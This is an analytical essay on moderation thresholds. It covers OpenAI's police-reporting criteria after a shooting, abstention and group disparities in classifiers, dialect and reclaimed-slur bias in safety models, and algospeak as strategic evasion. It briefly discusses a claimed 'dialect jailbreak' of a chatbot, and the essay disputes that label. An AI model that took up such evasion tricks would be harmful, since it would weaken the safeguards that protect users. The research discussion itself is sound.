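O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president writing to Canada's AI minister sixteen days later, confirmed that the automated system had detected the account and that people had reviewed it. The reviewers banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning". OpenAI learned after the shooting that the user had got around the ban by opening a second account.

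OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published two months after the ban, said that the company "may" tell the police about an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary has since written that the criteria became more flexible because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a weapon or a time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. O'Leary dated the change to "several months" before the letter, and according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, the company did not answer when asked for the date.

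The reviewers faced two separate questions. The first was whether this person would attack someone, a factual question that nobody could have answered with certainty in June 2025. The second was whether the conversations met OpenAI's standard of "credible and imminent planning", and words like "credible" and "imminent" have borderline cases. The reviewers may have applied the standard correctly and still been wrong about the danger. The same conversations now get a different answer because OpenAI changed the rule, though there is no new evidence about what the user typed.

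Accounts differ on whether the reviewers agreed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that, according to victims' lawyers, the investigations team saw a credible threat and wanted to tell the police, but the company's public affairs side overruled them. OpenAI denies that its head of global affairs was involved or that public relations played any part. No court has decided yet. If the lawyers are right, the trained reviewers had settled the case before others in the company reversed their decision.

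The threshold is hard to set because it depends on how bad a needless police report is compared with a preventable attack, and OpenAI can't determine that from the conversations. If it counted a needless report as one thousandth as bad as a preventable attack, it should report anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of attacking. Of every thousand people just above that threshold, about 999 would never have hurt anybody. Some of them would be novelists, and some would be people in distress who might stop confiding in anyone. If OpenAI counted a needless report as ten times as bad as that, the threshold would rise to about 1%.

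Several people have argued that the company shouldn't be choosing the threshold for reporting. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called for a national minimum standard. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that companies should be more open about how they decide, rather than report more to the police. In a column on the case, the South Korean lawyer 정 (2026) points out that a company may have a legal duty to report even when a case falls below its internal threshold. 정 also notes that a company that looks for danger may take on more responsibility than one that never looks, which creates an awkward incentive.

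By April, Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to OpenAI's protocols and was preparing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. This is closer to the oversight Green recommends than adding another reviewer would be.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. The number could reflect the looser criteria, more users or better detection. To judge the new threshold, outsiders would need to know how many cases the reviewers considered and how many of the people they reported turned out to be dangerous. The police may often not know the second figure themselves.

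## How abstention shifts errors between demographic and dialect groups

A review band can make automatic decisions more accurate on average but less accurate for some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in datasets where models tend to learn a shortcut. For example, in one set of celebrity photographs, most of the blond people are women, so a model trained to recognise blond hair partly learns to recognise women.

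The researchers split each dataset into groups by the correct answer and the shortcut. The photographs formed four groups, one of which was blond men. The researchers trained standard neural networks for average performance, without group labels, and then had the networks abstain on the items where their confidence was lowest. The last column shows results for the group that had the lowest accuracy before any abstention.

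| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Worst group's accuracy as abstention rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 202,599 photos | Hair colour | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds, 11,788 photos | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Rose and fell |
| CheXpert-device, 156,848 chest X-rays | Fluid around the lung | Chest tube or other device | Rose and fell |
| CivilComments, 448,000 comments | Toxicity | Mention of Christianity | Rose and fell |
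| MultiNLI, 412,349 sentence pairs | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Abstaining improved average accuracy on all five datasets. But on photographs of blond men, which made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples, the model was more likely to be wrong the more confident it was. On MultiNLI, abstaining on half of all items raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. A second way of measuring confidence gave similar results.

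Doctors treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does worst on patients who have fluid but no tube, including some who are still undiagnosed. If the model is wrong about such a patient with high confidence, abstention won't send the X-ray to a doctor.

Jones and colleagues also compared each system with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of right and wrong decisions but abstained without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse on the worst group, so abstention mostly helped groups whose decisions were already accurate.

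### Confidence with a sign

The explanation uses the margin, which is the model's confidence, made positive if its answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Jones and colleagues measure confidence as half the log-odds of the chosen answer, so a probability of 0.5 gives 0 and a probability of about 0.88 gives 1. A system that abstains below a confidence of 1 drops every item with a margin between −1 and 1. It keeps right answers with margins above 1 and wrong answers with margins below −1.

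Suppose that each group's margins follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Mean margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Share sent to review | Accuracy on the rest | Wrong automatic decisions per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 30% | 99% | 67, then 6 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 62% | 82% | 309, then 67 |
| −0.2 | 42% | 67% | 35% | 579, then 212 |

With these curves, an answer with confidence c has odds of e^(2μc) of being right, where μ is the group's mean margin. In the group with a mean margin of 1.5, answers with a confidence of 0.1 are right 57% of the time and those with a confidence of 1 are right 95% of the time. In the group with a mean margin of −0.2, those rates are 49% and 40%. Abstention removes the least confident answers, which in the second group are the most likely to be right.

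Jones and colleagues proved a more general version. If the distribution of a group's margins is symmetric and meets a mild condition on its shape, as normal distributions do, a group that starts at 50% accuracy or more becomes steadily more accurate with abstention, and one that starts below 50% becomes steadily less accurate. The theorem doesn't cover the worst groups in the bird and X-ray data. Those groups started above 50%, but their margins were lopsided, with a long tail of confident mistakes.

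Overall accuracy can hide this. If the group at −0.2 supplies 5% of the items and the group at 1.5 supplies the rest, abstention raises overall accuracy from 91% to 98%, but it also raises the small group's share of the wrong automatic decisions from 31% to 64%.

Still, abstaining never creates a wrong automatic decision, and the figures in the last column of the table fall for every group. If reviewers made no mistakes and caused no delay, all three groups would benefit. The drop from 42% to 35% means the remaining automatic decisions are less reliable.

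The gap in error rates between the top two groups narrows from 24 to 17 percentage points, but the relative gap widens. The group at 0.5 starts with about five times the error rate of the group at 1.5 and ends with about twenty times.

### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

Classifiers for abusive language have used certain words and grammar as a shortcut for detecting abuse. African American English is a dialect with regular rules, in which "She at the library studying" is an ordinary sentence. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets labelled tweets in this dialect offensive up to twice as often as others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews this history. Part of the bias came from the annotators who labelled the data, since annotators called fewer tweets offensive when Sap's team told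 them the likely dialect.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, were harder still. Four models correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed uses in HateCheck, a 2021 test suite. Abstention tends to lower accuracy when it starts in that range, though accuracy alone doesn't show how confident the models were in their mistakes.

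Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran an older open classifier, toxic-bert, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity scores were 0.28 and 0.15, and the classifier flagged the African American English tweets more often at every threshold except the extremes. Ghimire counted all the tweets as harmless, though some probably weren't. In another of Ghimire's examples, the model gave 0.68 to "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" and 0.90 to the same sentence about a Muslim. If a platform sent scores between 0.3 and 0.7 to a reviewer and automatically removed anything higher, it would remove the sentence about a Muslim without the human review that the other sentence would get.

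*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems in five commercial services. Across about five million queries sent in 2024, the services over-flagged reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech. In one set of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them toxic, Google's service labelled 385 toxic.

Language models can take context into account, but the eight tested in *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) agreed little with community members about posts containing slurs. The test used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and judged by at least five members of the relevant community. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the majority of those members ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every model. WildGuard, a model built to screen chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed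 use as harmful.

These results call for caution because the test used only 100 posts per slur, the models are now old, and WildGuard was used for a task outside its intended purpose. The annotators also assumed that each post's author belonged to the community. The paper does not describe giving the models this assumption, so some of the disagreement may come from missing context. Knowing who the speaker is would often help settle the meaning of a reclaimed slur, as with the firework question.

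Chance and Chang also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, which improved performance for four models and worsened it for two. Google's ShieldGemma improved mainly because its scores fell for both kinds of post, which also raises the risk of missing real abuse.

Sabadin and colleagues tested newer open models on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote it. In English, three models built for safety screening flagged between 26% and 61% of these sentences. The smallest model flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs. The test sentences are deliberately difficult, so the rates on ordinary posts should be much lower.

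For chatbots, the evidence on dialect is less clear. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had two small models complete sentences from Wikipedia. One model, Gemma 3, failed to answer 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be a Black man than a white man. The gap nearly vanished when the request used African American English and stated no identity, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak". That name seems too strong. About 98% of the failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than safety refusals. There were 630 evasions with the stated Black identity, 116 with the dialect and 95 with plain English and no stated identity, so most of the drop came from leaving out the identity. The dialect prompt was also a single sentence, which the researchers wrote with a language model's help.

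### Wrong decisions, delay and confident errors

Abstention can hurt the speakers of a dialect in three ways, and a fix for one may do nothing for the others.

Some groups may face a higher error rate among the decisions the software makes alone. In the margin example, 65% of the automatic decisions about the weakest group are wrong, compared with 1% for the strongest.

Groups whose items go to review more often may also wait longer for a decision. The system in that example sends two thirds of the weakest group's items to review and less than a third of the strongest group's. Even if the reviewers get everything right, a harmless joke in one dialect appears at once while the same joke in another waits in a queue, perhaps with reduced reach. Adding reviewers shortens this delay.

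More reviewers can't help with confident errors, because those never enter the review queue. The weakest group has 212 confident errors per 1,000 items, and the strongest has 6. Widening the band to margins between −2 and 2 would cut the weakest group's figure to 36, but it would send 95% of that group's items to review. Running a model several times and averaging the answers may not reveal its uncertainty either. When Chance and Chang repeated their questions, the models gave nearly the same reasons each time, and three of the models repeated themselves almost word for word.

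Qwen3Guard, one of the model families that Sabadin and colleagues tested, has a built-in middle label, "Controversial". In ten of the eleven languages, its smallest version labelled 40–50% of the harmless look-alikes "Unsafe" and 78–85% either "Unsafe" or "Controversial". A platform that blocked "Unsafe" posts and reviewed "Controversial" ones would therefore delay roughly a third of these harmless posts and block a larger share without review.

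When a classifier is confident that hateful text is safe, the people the text targets are left unprotected. The larger Qwen3Guard model failed to label implicit hate "Unsafe" in 9% of cases in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters, though it may have labelled some of those cases "Controversial" rather than safe. It was clearly better than the small model at telling hate from similar but non-hateful text in nine languages, but barely better in Arabic and Hindi, so the gap between languages was wider with the larger model.

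### Remedies and what they cost

Jones and colleagues recommend making accuracy more equal across groups before letting the system abstain. They retrained their models with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the group where the model is doing worst instead of the average loss. The worst groups' accuracy then rose consistently as the models abstained more, at about the same rate as in the hypothetical group-blind system, though it fell slightly short on the bird and X-ray data. Developers need group labels for the training data, but the model doesn't need them when it makes a decision. For dialect, someone would have to label thousands of posts by how their authors speak.

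Two groups in the comment data still improved only slowly. The pattern returned to normal when the researchers left out comments that 50% to 60% of annotators had called toxic. They suggest those labels were noisy. The definition of toxicity could equally leave some of those comments undecided, in which case no training method would make the model accurate on them.

Accuracy can also differ between dialects. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score possible answers while developers train a chatbot, and found them about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African American Language than on mainstream English.

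A second approach builds fairness into the abstention rule. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) let the operator choose what share of each group's items the system decides. Among those items, the system must give each group the same share of positive decisions, here removals, while making as few errors as that constraint allows. They prove that the best rule abstains on a range of scores whose centre and width depend on the group. The fairness requirement sets the centre, while the width depends on both that requirement and the share of items the operator chose. An operator can add the rule to an existing classifier using only unlabelled data.

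Suppose two groups each write 1,000 posts, with 80 violations in the first group and 20 in the second. The platform has a perfect classifier, but a fairness requirement obliges it to remove the same number of posts from each group. Without abstention, this causes at least 60 errors. If the platform instead sends 100 posts from each group to review, it can automatically remove 20 and allow 880 from each without error. The reviewers receive the first group's other 60 violations. The automatic decisions now satisfy the fairness requirement, but if the reviewers apply the rule correctly, the final removals are still 80 and 20.

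Schreuder and Chzhen's method moves the unequal part of the work to human reviewers, and they warn that it assumes those reviewers are accurate and fair. Research on dialect bias gives some reason to doubt that assumption. In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Showing reviewers a post's likely dialect might help, as it did for annotators in a 2019 study.

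A simpler option is to give each group its own thresholds. This works well if the classifier's scores for one dialect are too high by a steady amount, but badly if the classifier can't tell abuse from ordinary speech in that dialect. In the margin example, the group at 0.5 has 82% accuracy on its automatic decisions. Widening its band to margins between −2 and 2 raises that to about 91%, still short of the strongest group's 99%. It also sends 93% of the group's posts to review, which delays decisions on them.

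Separate thresholds, like Schreuder and Chzhen's rule, also require the platform to know or guess each user's group. The platform will often misjudge dialect from a short post, and treating posts with identical scores differently because of who wrote them may be unlawful in some places. Sabadin and colleagues add that lowering a system's sensitivity for a dialect reduces protection for that dialect's speakers, because some of the abuse they receive is in the same dialect.

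### When people receive prediction sets

A platform could instead show reviewers a conformal prediction set, the list of labels that the classifier can't rule out. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether such lists help equally with different groups. They assigned 200 people to each of three tasks and gave each person 50 questions. A quarter of the 600 participants worked unaided, and the rest saw sets designed to include the correct label 90% of the time.

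Some participants got ordinary conformal sets, and others got sets calibrated separately for each group of people in the photos, biographies or recordings, so that the sets included the right answer equally often for every group. Many researchers had treated this equal coverage as the standard of fairness for these methods. Cresswell and colleagues measured how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer for each group, then divided the largest improvement by the smallest, so a ratio of 1 means the sets helped every group equally.

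| Task | Groups | Ordinary sets | Equalised coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photo | Age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography | Gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a voice | Gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equalising coverage made the help less equal in all three tasks. In the photo task, it reduced the largest difference in coverage between age groups from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6. It did so by adding more options for the groups that the model found difficult, which increased the largest difference in average set size from 0.75 options to 3.16. Participants did better with smaller sets, so the benefit went to the groups that were already easy. For photos of older people, the odds of a correct answer were 8% higher with ordinary sets than without help and 9% lower with equalised sets than without help, although neither difference was statistically significant.

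Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising the size of the prediction sets instead of their coverage, or equalising how often a set contains a single answer. Their tasks had 8 to 20 possible answers, so the advice may not carry over to a choice between "safe" and "harmful". Equal coverage would give reviewers more sets containing both labels, which are no help, for a dialect the classifier handles poorly. Equal set sizes would avoid this, but more of the one-label sets for that dialect would be wrong, and reviewers tend to follow wrong suggestions.

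## How users adapt to moderation thresholds

Many people change how they write after a platform sets its thresholds, but the calculations so far assume that they don't. On TikTok, people write "unalive" for "kill" and "seggs" for "sex" because they expect the app to hide posts that contain the plain words. Linguists and journalists call such substitutes algospeak. Some, such as "unalive", have spread to offline speech, according to a Scientific American interview with the linguist Adam Aleksic.

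### Why people write in code

*How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) reports interviews from the summer of 2022 with 19 creators who used algospeak and had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. Most had received at least one violation notice from TikTok, and they said the videos involved were always harmless, such as sex education. One queer creator said that TikTok kept removing posts as hate speech for using a reclaimed slur. Some suspected that the app was also hiding their videos without telling them.

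Several of the TikTok creators interviewed resented having to write in algospeak, and one complained of spending more time avoiding the moderation system than making useful videos. The interviews explain why people adapt, but they can't show how often TikTok was wrong, since the researchers chose people who already used algospeak and had only their accounts of what happened.

The habit of using substitute wording to avoid suppression has also spread to posts that run little risk of it. In *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, Calhoun and Fawcett (2023) found that people use substitutes to be creative, comment on society or signal their politics. Marginalised groups fear suppression most, according to a University of Illinois interview about that research, *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024).

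Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, measured how often creators altered words in the captions of 200,913 Chinese film-summary videos. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels, most of which also post on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. About 80% of the channels altered words at least occasionally, and 15% of the videos contained an altered word. Creators altered words about killing most, but still left them in plain form about 94% of the time. Zhao counted only one way of altering words, so the true rates of alteration are higher.

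### How often the suspicion is right

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often users are right when they suspect suppression, because the platforms don't release the data needed. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) reports that YouTube, Meta and TikTok all deny keeping lists of banned words. Some individual cases suggest that users are right, and others suggest that they are wrong.

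In August 2025, thousands of people posted about the Los Angeles protests against immigration raids as a "music festival" because they thought platforms were hiding posts about the protests. Aleksic found no evidence of this. Viewers enjoyed being in on the joke, so the coded videos did better than plain ones, which persuaded people that the censorship was real.

A larger test followed in January 2026, when American investors took over TikTok's US business and users accused it of burying political videos. Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026) reports an analysis by Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven colleagues. Posts about immigration raids and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein fell to almost nothing on 25 January, but so did posts about recipes and the Oscars. That pattern fits TikTok's explanation, a data centre failure, much better than it fits censorship.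 The researchers had view counts for more than 100,000 videos, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026), but they could not rule out that TikTok had suppressed a small number of posts.

TikTok users were partly right that the app was blocking the name "Epstein" in private messages. OPB's *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (2026) reported that the app blocked it in some messages but not others, and that the company was still looking for the cause.

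Other suspicions have had better support. Meta openly reduced the reach of political content between 2023 and 2025. In 2022 the advocacy group Accelerate Change compared TikTok videos in which influencers said words about voting aloud with versions in which they showed the words on handwritten signs. The spoken versions got 65% fewer views, according to Tubefilter (2022). The group took this as proof of suppression, but Gizmodo cautioned that it was a single limited study. Viewers may also have found the signs more interesting.

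Zhao ran a sample of captions through two commercial tools that creators use to check for risky words. The tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, and raised thousands of flags on words that creators had left alone. Creators and toolmakers therefore disagree about what is risky, but it is unclear who is right because the toolmakers are guessing too. A Douyin vice-president has dismissed some of the supposedly sensitive words as rumours and said that the restrictions apply only to e-commerce. Creators nevertheless altered words such as "first" and "most", which Chinese advertising law restricts, in videos that contained no adverts.

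### Gathering below the threshold

Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave the standard mathematical account of this behaviour in *Strategic Classification* (2015). They describe a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier, and the Contestant can then change each item at a cost before the Jury classifies it. The Contestant wants favourable decisions at the lowest cost. The Jury wants its decision on the changed item to match the right answer for the original one.

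For writers, a major drawback of using coded language to avoid moderation is that some readers won't understand it. The comedian Alex Pearlman, who started calling Epstein "the Island Man", told the BBC that a large part of the audience won't know who that is. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) found a similar tradeoff in tests on seven language models. The more the wording of a message changed, the less often the models detected its content and the less well they could recover its meaning.

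Suppose that keeping a post up is worth 10 to its writer, and that the writer loses 2.5 for each 0.1 taken off its score. The writer will lower the score by up to 0.4 to keep the post up. If the platform removes everything above a published threshold of 0.7, every post can get under it. The Jury can allow for this by publishing a threshold of 0.3 instead. Posts that start above 0.7 would then need a reduction of more than 0.4, so the platform removes exactly the posts it wanted to remove. But writers whose posts start between 0.3 and 0.7 have to alter them to keep them up. In the earlier example of 100 comments, that means 20 writers, ten of whom had broken no rule.

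This solution is easy to find because each post has a single score and changing it takes every writer the same effort. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general cost functions, no efficient method can find even a nearly optimal classifier unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows, under a similar assumption, that it is also hard to find a classifier that no small change would improve.

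A review band gives writers two thresholds to get under. Suppose the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.7, the other values are the same as before, and a post in review is worth 5 to its writer because it may stay up for hours and the reviewer may not remove it. Getting under either threshold then gains the writer 5, which makes it worth lowering the score by up to 0.2. Posts between 0.7 and 0.9 move to just under 0.7, and posts between 0.3 and 0.5 move to just under 0.3. Suppose also that eight of the ten posts originally scored between 0.7 and 0.9 break the rule, as do all ten above 0.9.

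| Score | Comments before | Of which break the rule | Comments after | Of which break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 60 | 3 | 70 | 7 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| Above 0.7 | 20 | 18 | 10 | 10 |

The queue is as long as before, so a manager who tracked only its length would not notice that half the comments in it are different. The share of violations in the queue rises from 50% to 70%, and the two false alarms disappear, but misses rise from three to seven. At the earlier prices, the total cost roughly doubles, from $74 to $150.

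The scores also stop being calibrated, mostly just below the thresholds. Ten comments have moved to about 0.29, and four of them break the rule. Another ten have moved to about 0.69, and eight of them break it. A chart of the scores would show a cluster of comments just below each threshold and a gap just above it. The clusters would be much less tidy on a real platform, because changing a comment takes some writers more effort than others and writers can only guess at their scores.

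Hiding posts until a reviewer approves them doesn't solve the problem. A writer who expects a reviewer to reject a post now gains nothing from having it in the band, and will make the effort to lower its score by up to 0.4 to get it out. All ten violations in the original band would drop below 0.3, where no reviewer looks, and the number of missed violations would rise to 13.

### Secrecy, retraining, spot checks and graded penalties

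Platforms mostly respond by keeping their thresholds secret. Whether this works depends on how much writers already know. Take again the single threshold at 0.7, and suppose writers think it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Lowering a post's score by 0.1 adds one sixth to its chance of passing. That gain is worth about 1.7, less than the 2.5 the writer loses by altering the post, so no one does it. But if writers have narrowed the range to between 0.6 and 0.8, the same reduction adds one half to the chance and is worth 5. Writers then lower their scores to 0.6, including those at 0.65, whose posts would have passed anyway. Partial knowledge of the threshold therefore leads writers to alter their posts more than they would if it were published.

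*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) models a platform that can choose how much to reveal about its classifier to people who have beliefs about it but don't know it exactly. Finding the best amount to reveal is computationally hard if those beliefs can take any form.

The practical objection to keeping thresholds secret is that users pool what they know. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2024) describe users who test each other's suspicions of shadow banning and report the results, which narrows the range in which a threshold could lie. The digital rights group EFF also objects to secrecy as unfair, comparing a secretive platform to a boss who won't tell you what your job is in case you only pretend to be good at it.

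The opposite approach is to retrain the classifier often so that it keeps up with changes in writers' wording. After training on the ten comments that scored 0.29, the classifier scores similar ones at 0.4 and sends them to review. The writers can then change their wording again. One creator whom Klug and colleagues interviewed did this after deciding that TikTok had worked out the old substitutes. Retraining can also harm people who use the substitute words in their ordinary sense. TikTok users have used "accountant" to mean a sex worker, and a classifier that learns this may start flagging comments about real accountants.

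Random review below the threshold supplies the labels for low-scoring posts that the review queue can't, and even a modest sample from just under 0.3 would reveal the cluster of posts there. But it is a weak deterrent. If the platform reviewed one in ten posts below 0.3, a writer in the band would still be willing to change a post enough to lower its score by 0.18, instead of 0.2. Facebook's reviewers couldn't manage even that many checks. The company could concentrate the checks on scores between 0.25 and 0.3, but then 0.25 would become the new threshold.

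Graded penalties remove the sudden drop in reach that makes it worthwhile to gather just below a threshold. Suppose that a post's reach falls steadily from full at a score of 0.2 to nothing at 0.8. Lowering the score by 0.1 wins back one sixth of the audience, which is again worth 1.7 to the writer, less than the 2.5 the writer loses by altering the post, so nobody makes the change. The gain is the same as under the secret threshold because, on average, losing a sixth of the audience is as bad for the writer as a one-in-six chance of losing all of it. Unlike secrecy, graded penalties still work when everyone knows the rule. They also suit Zuckerberg's aim of making posts near the line less rewarding.

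The drawback is that harmless posts with middling scores lose part of their audience. The deterrent also works only if altering a post is burdensome enough. If the burden of lowering a score by 0.1 were only 1, every writer above 0.2 would alter their posts to get down to 0.2. Creators suspect suppression when a post does unexpectedly badly, so a platform that replaced removals with unexplained demotions could end up with more algospeak.

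### When the meaning of a word is changing

Most algospeak, such as "unalive", is clear to readers who know the term, so it doesn't make a rule any vaguer. A classifier that doesn't recognise it is out of date, and new training data will fix that.

Borrowed words are harder because people also use them innocently. "Music festival" can be code for a protest, and "swimmers" has meant vaccinated people. Zhao found an altered Chinese term that could stand for either "kill a person" or "dead person", which a rule against threats would treat very differently. The rest of the post usually shows which meaning the writer intended, but the right score for the word alone depends on how common the coded use is. If "accountant" means a sex worker in 2% of the posts that use it in January and 30% in June, the score should rise, even though real accountants haven't changed what they write.

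Real vagueness can appear when a rule depends on how people use a word. Suppose a platform bans slurs, and over ten years a harmless nickname for some group gradually becomes a clear slur. Partway through that change, even a person who knew every use of the word and the intention behind each one might be unable to say whether it had become a slur. As with "bot", a better classifier wouldn't settle the question.

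Reclaimed slurs move in the other direction, from insult to affectionate use, and written policies can also leave it unclear whether they are allowed. Chance and Chang point out that the policy for Google's ShieldGemma prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group. A slur that members of the group use with affection seems to fit both clauses.

Unlike the doubt about "bot", this kind of vagueness may go away by itself. Once nearly everyone uses the nickname as an insult, it is no longer a borderline case. Such changes in usage can also make an old ruling out of date even if the rule stays the same, so platforms that treat rulings as precedents would need to revisit those that depend on slang.

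### What language models can do with coded words

In March 2026 Meta said that its newer AI systems can understand "rapidly changing and regionally-specific code words, emoji meanings, and slang" and cover the languages of 98% of people online. Its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. Meta gave no test results for slang, and its main example had little to do with code words. In that example, the system detected a fake shop from a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address.

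Independent tests, mostly of weaker models, show worse results. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested four models on coded language in Chinese online reviews, including words that writers replace with similar-sounding ones. GPT-5-mini found 61% of these ambiguous homophones and was right about two thirds of the time when it reported one. Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B found 27% and was right only a quarter of the time. All four are well behind today's best models, so these figures are a poor guide to what Meta's systems can do, though they may better reflect the small, cheap models that a platform might run on every post.

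Context seems to help models interpret coded language. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of whether language models can decode extremist slang, describes an earlier test on coded antisemitic terms in which models did better after the researchers explained what a dog whistle is. Zhao used GPT-4o to find altered words in the Chinese captions, then checked every suggestion by hand and kept 2,067 terms whose meaning was clear. So even an old model was good enough to propose meanings for a person to confirm.

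All of these tests use words that somebody had already noticed and collected. A platform also needs to know how well a model handles a new coded term in its first days, when there are few examples to learn from. Researchers could measure this by saving posts from the week when a term such as "music festival" takes off, and testing only models whose training ended before then.
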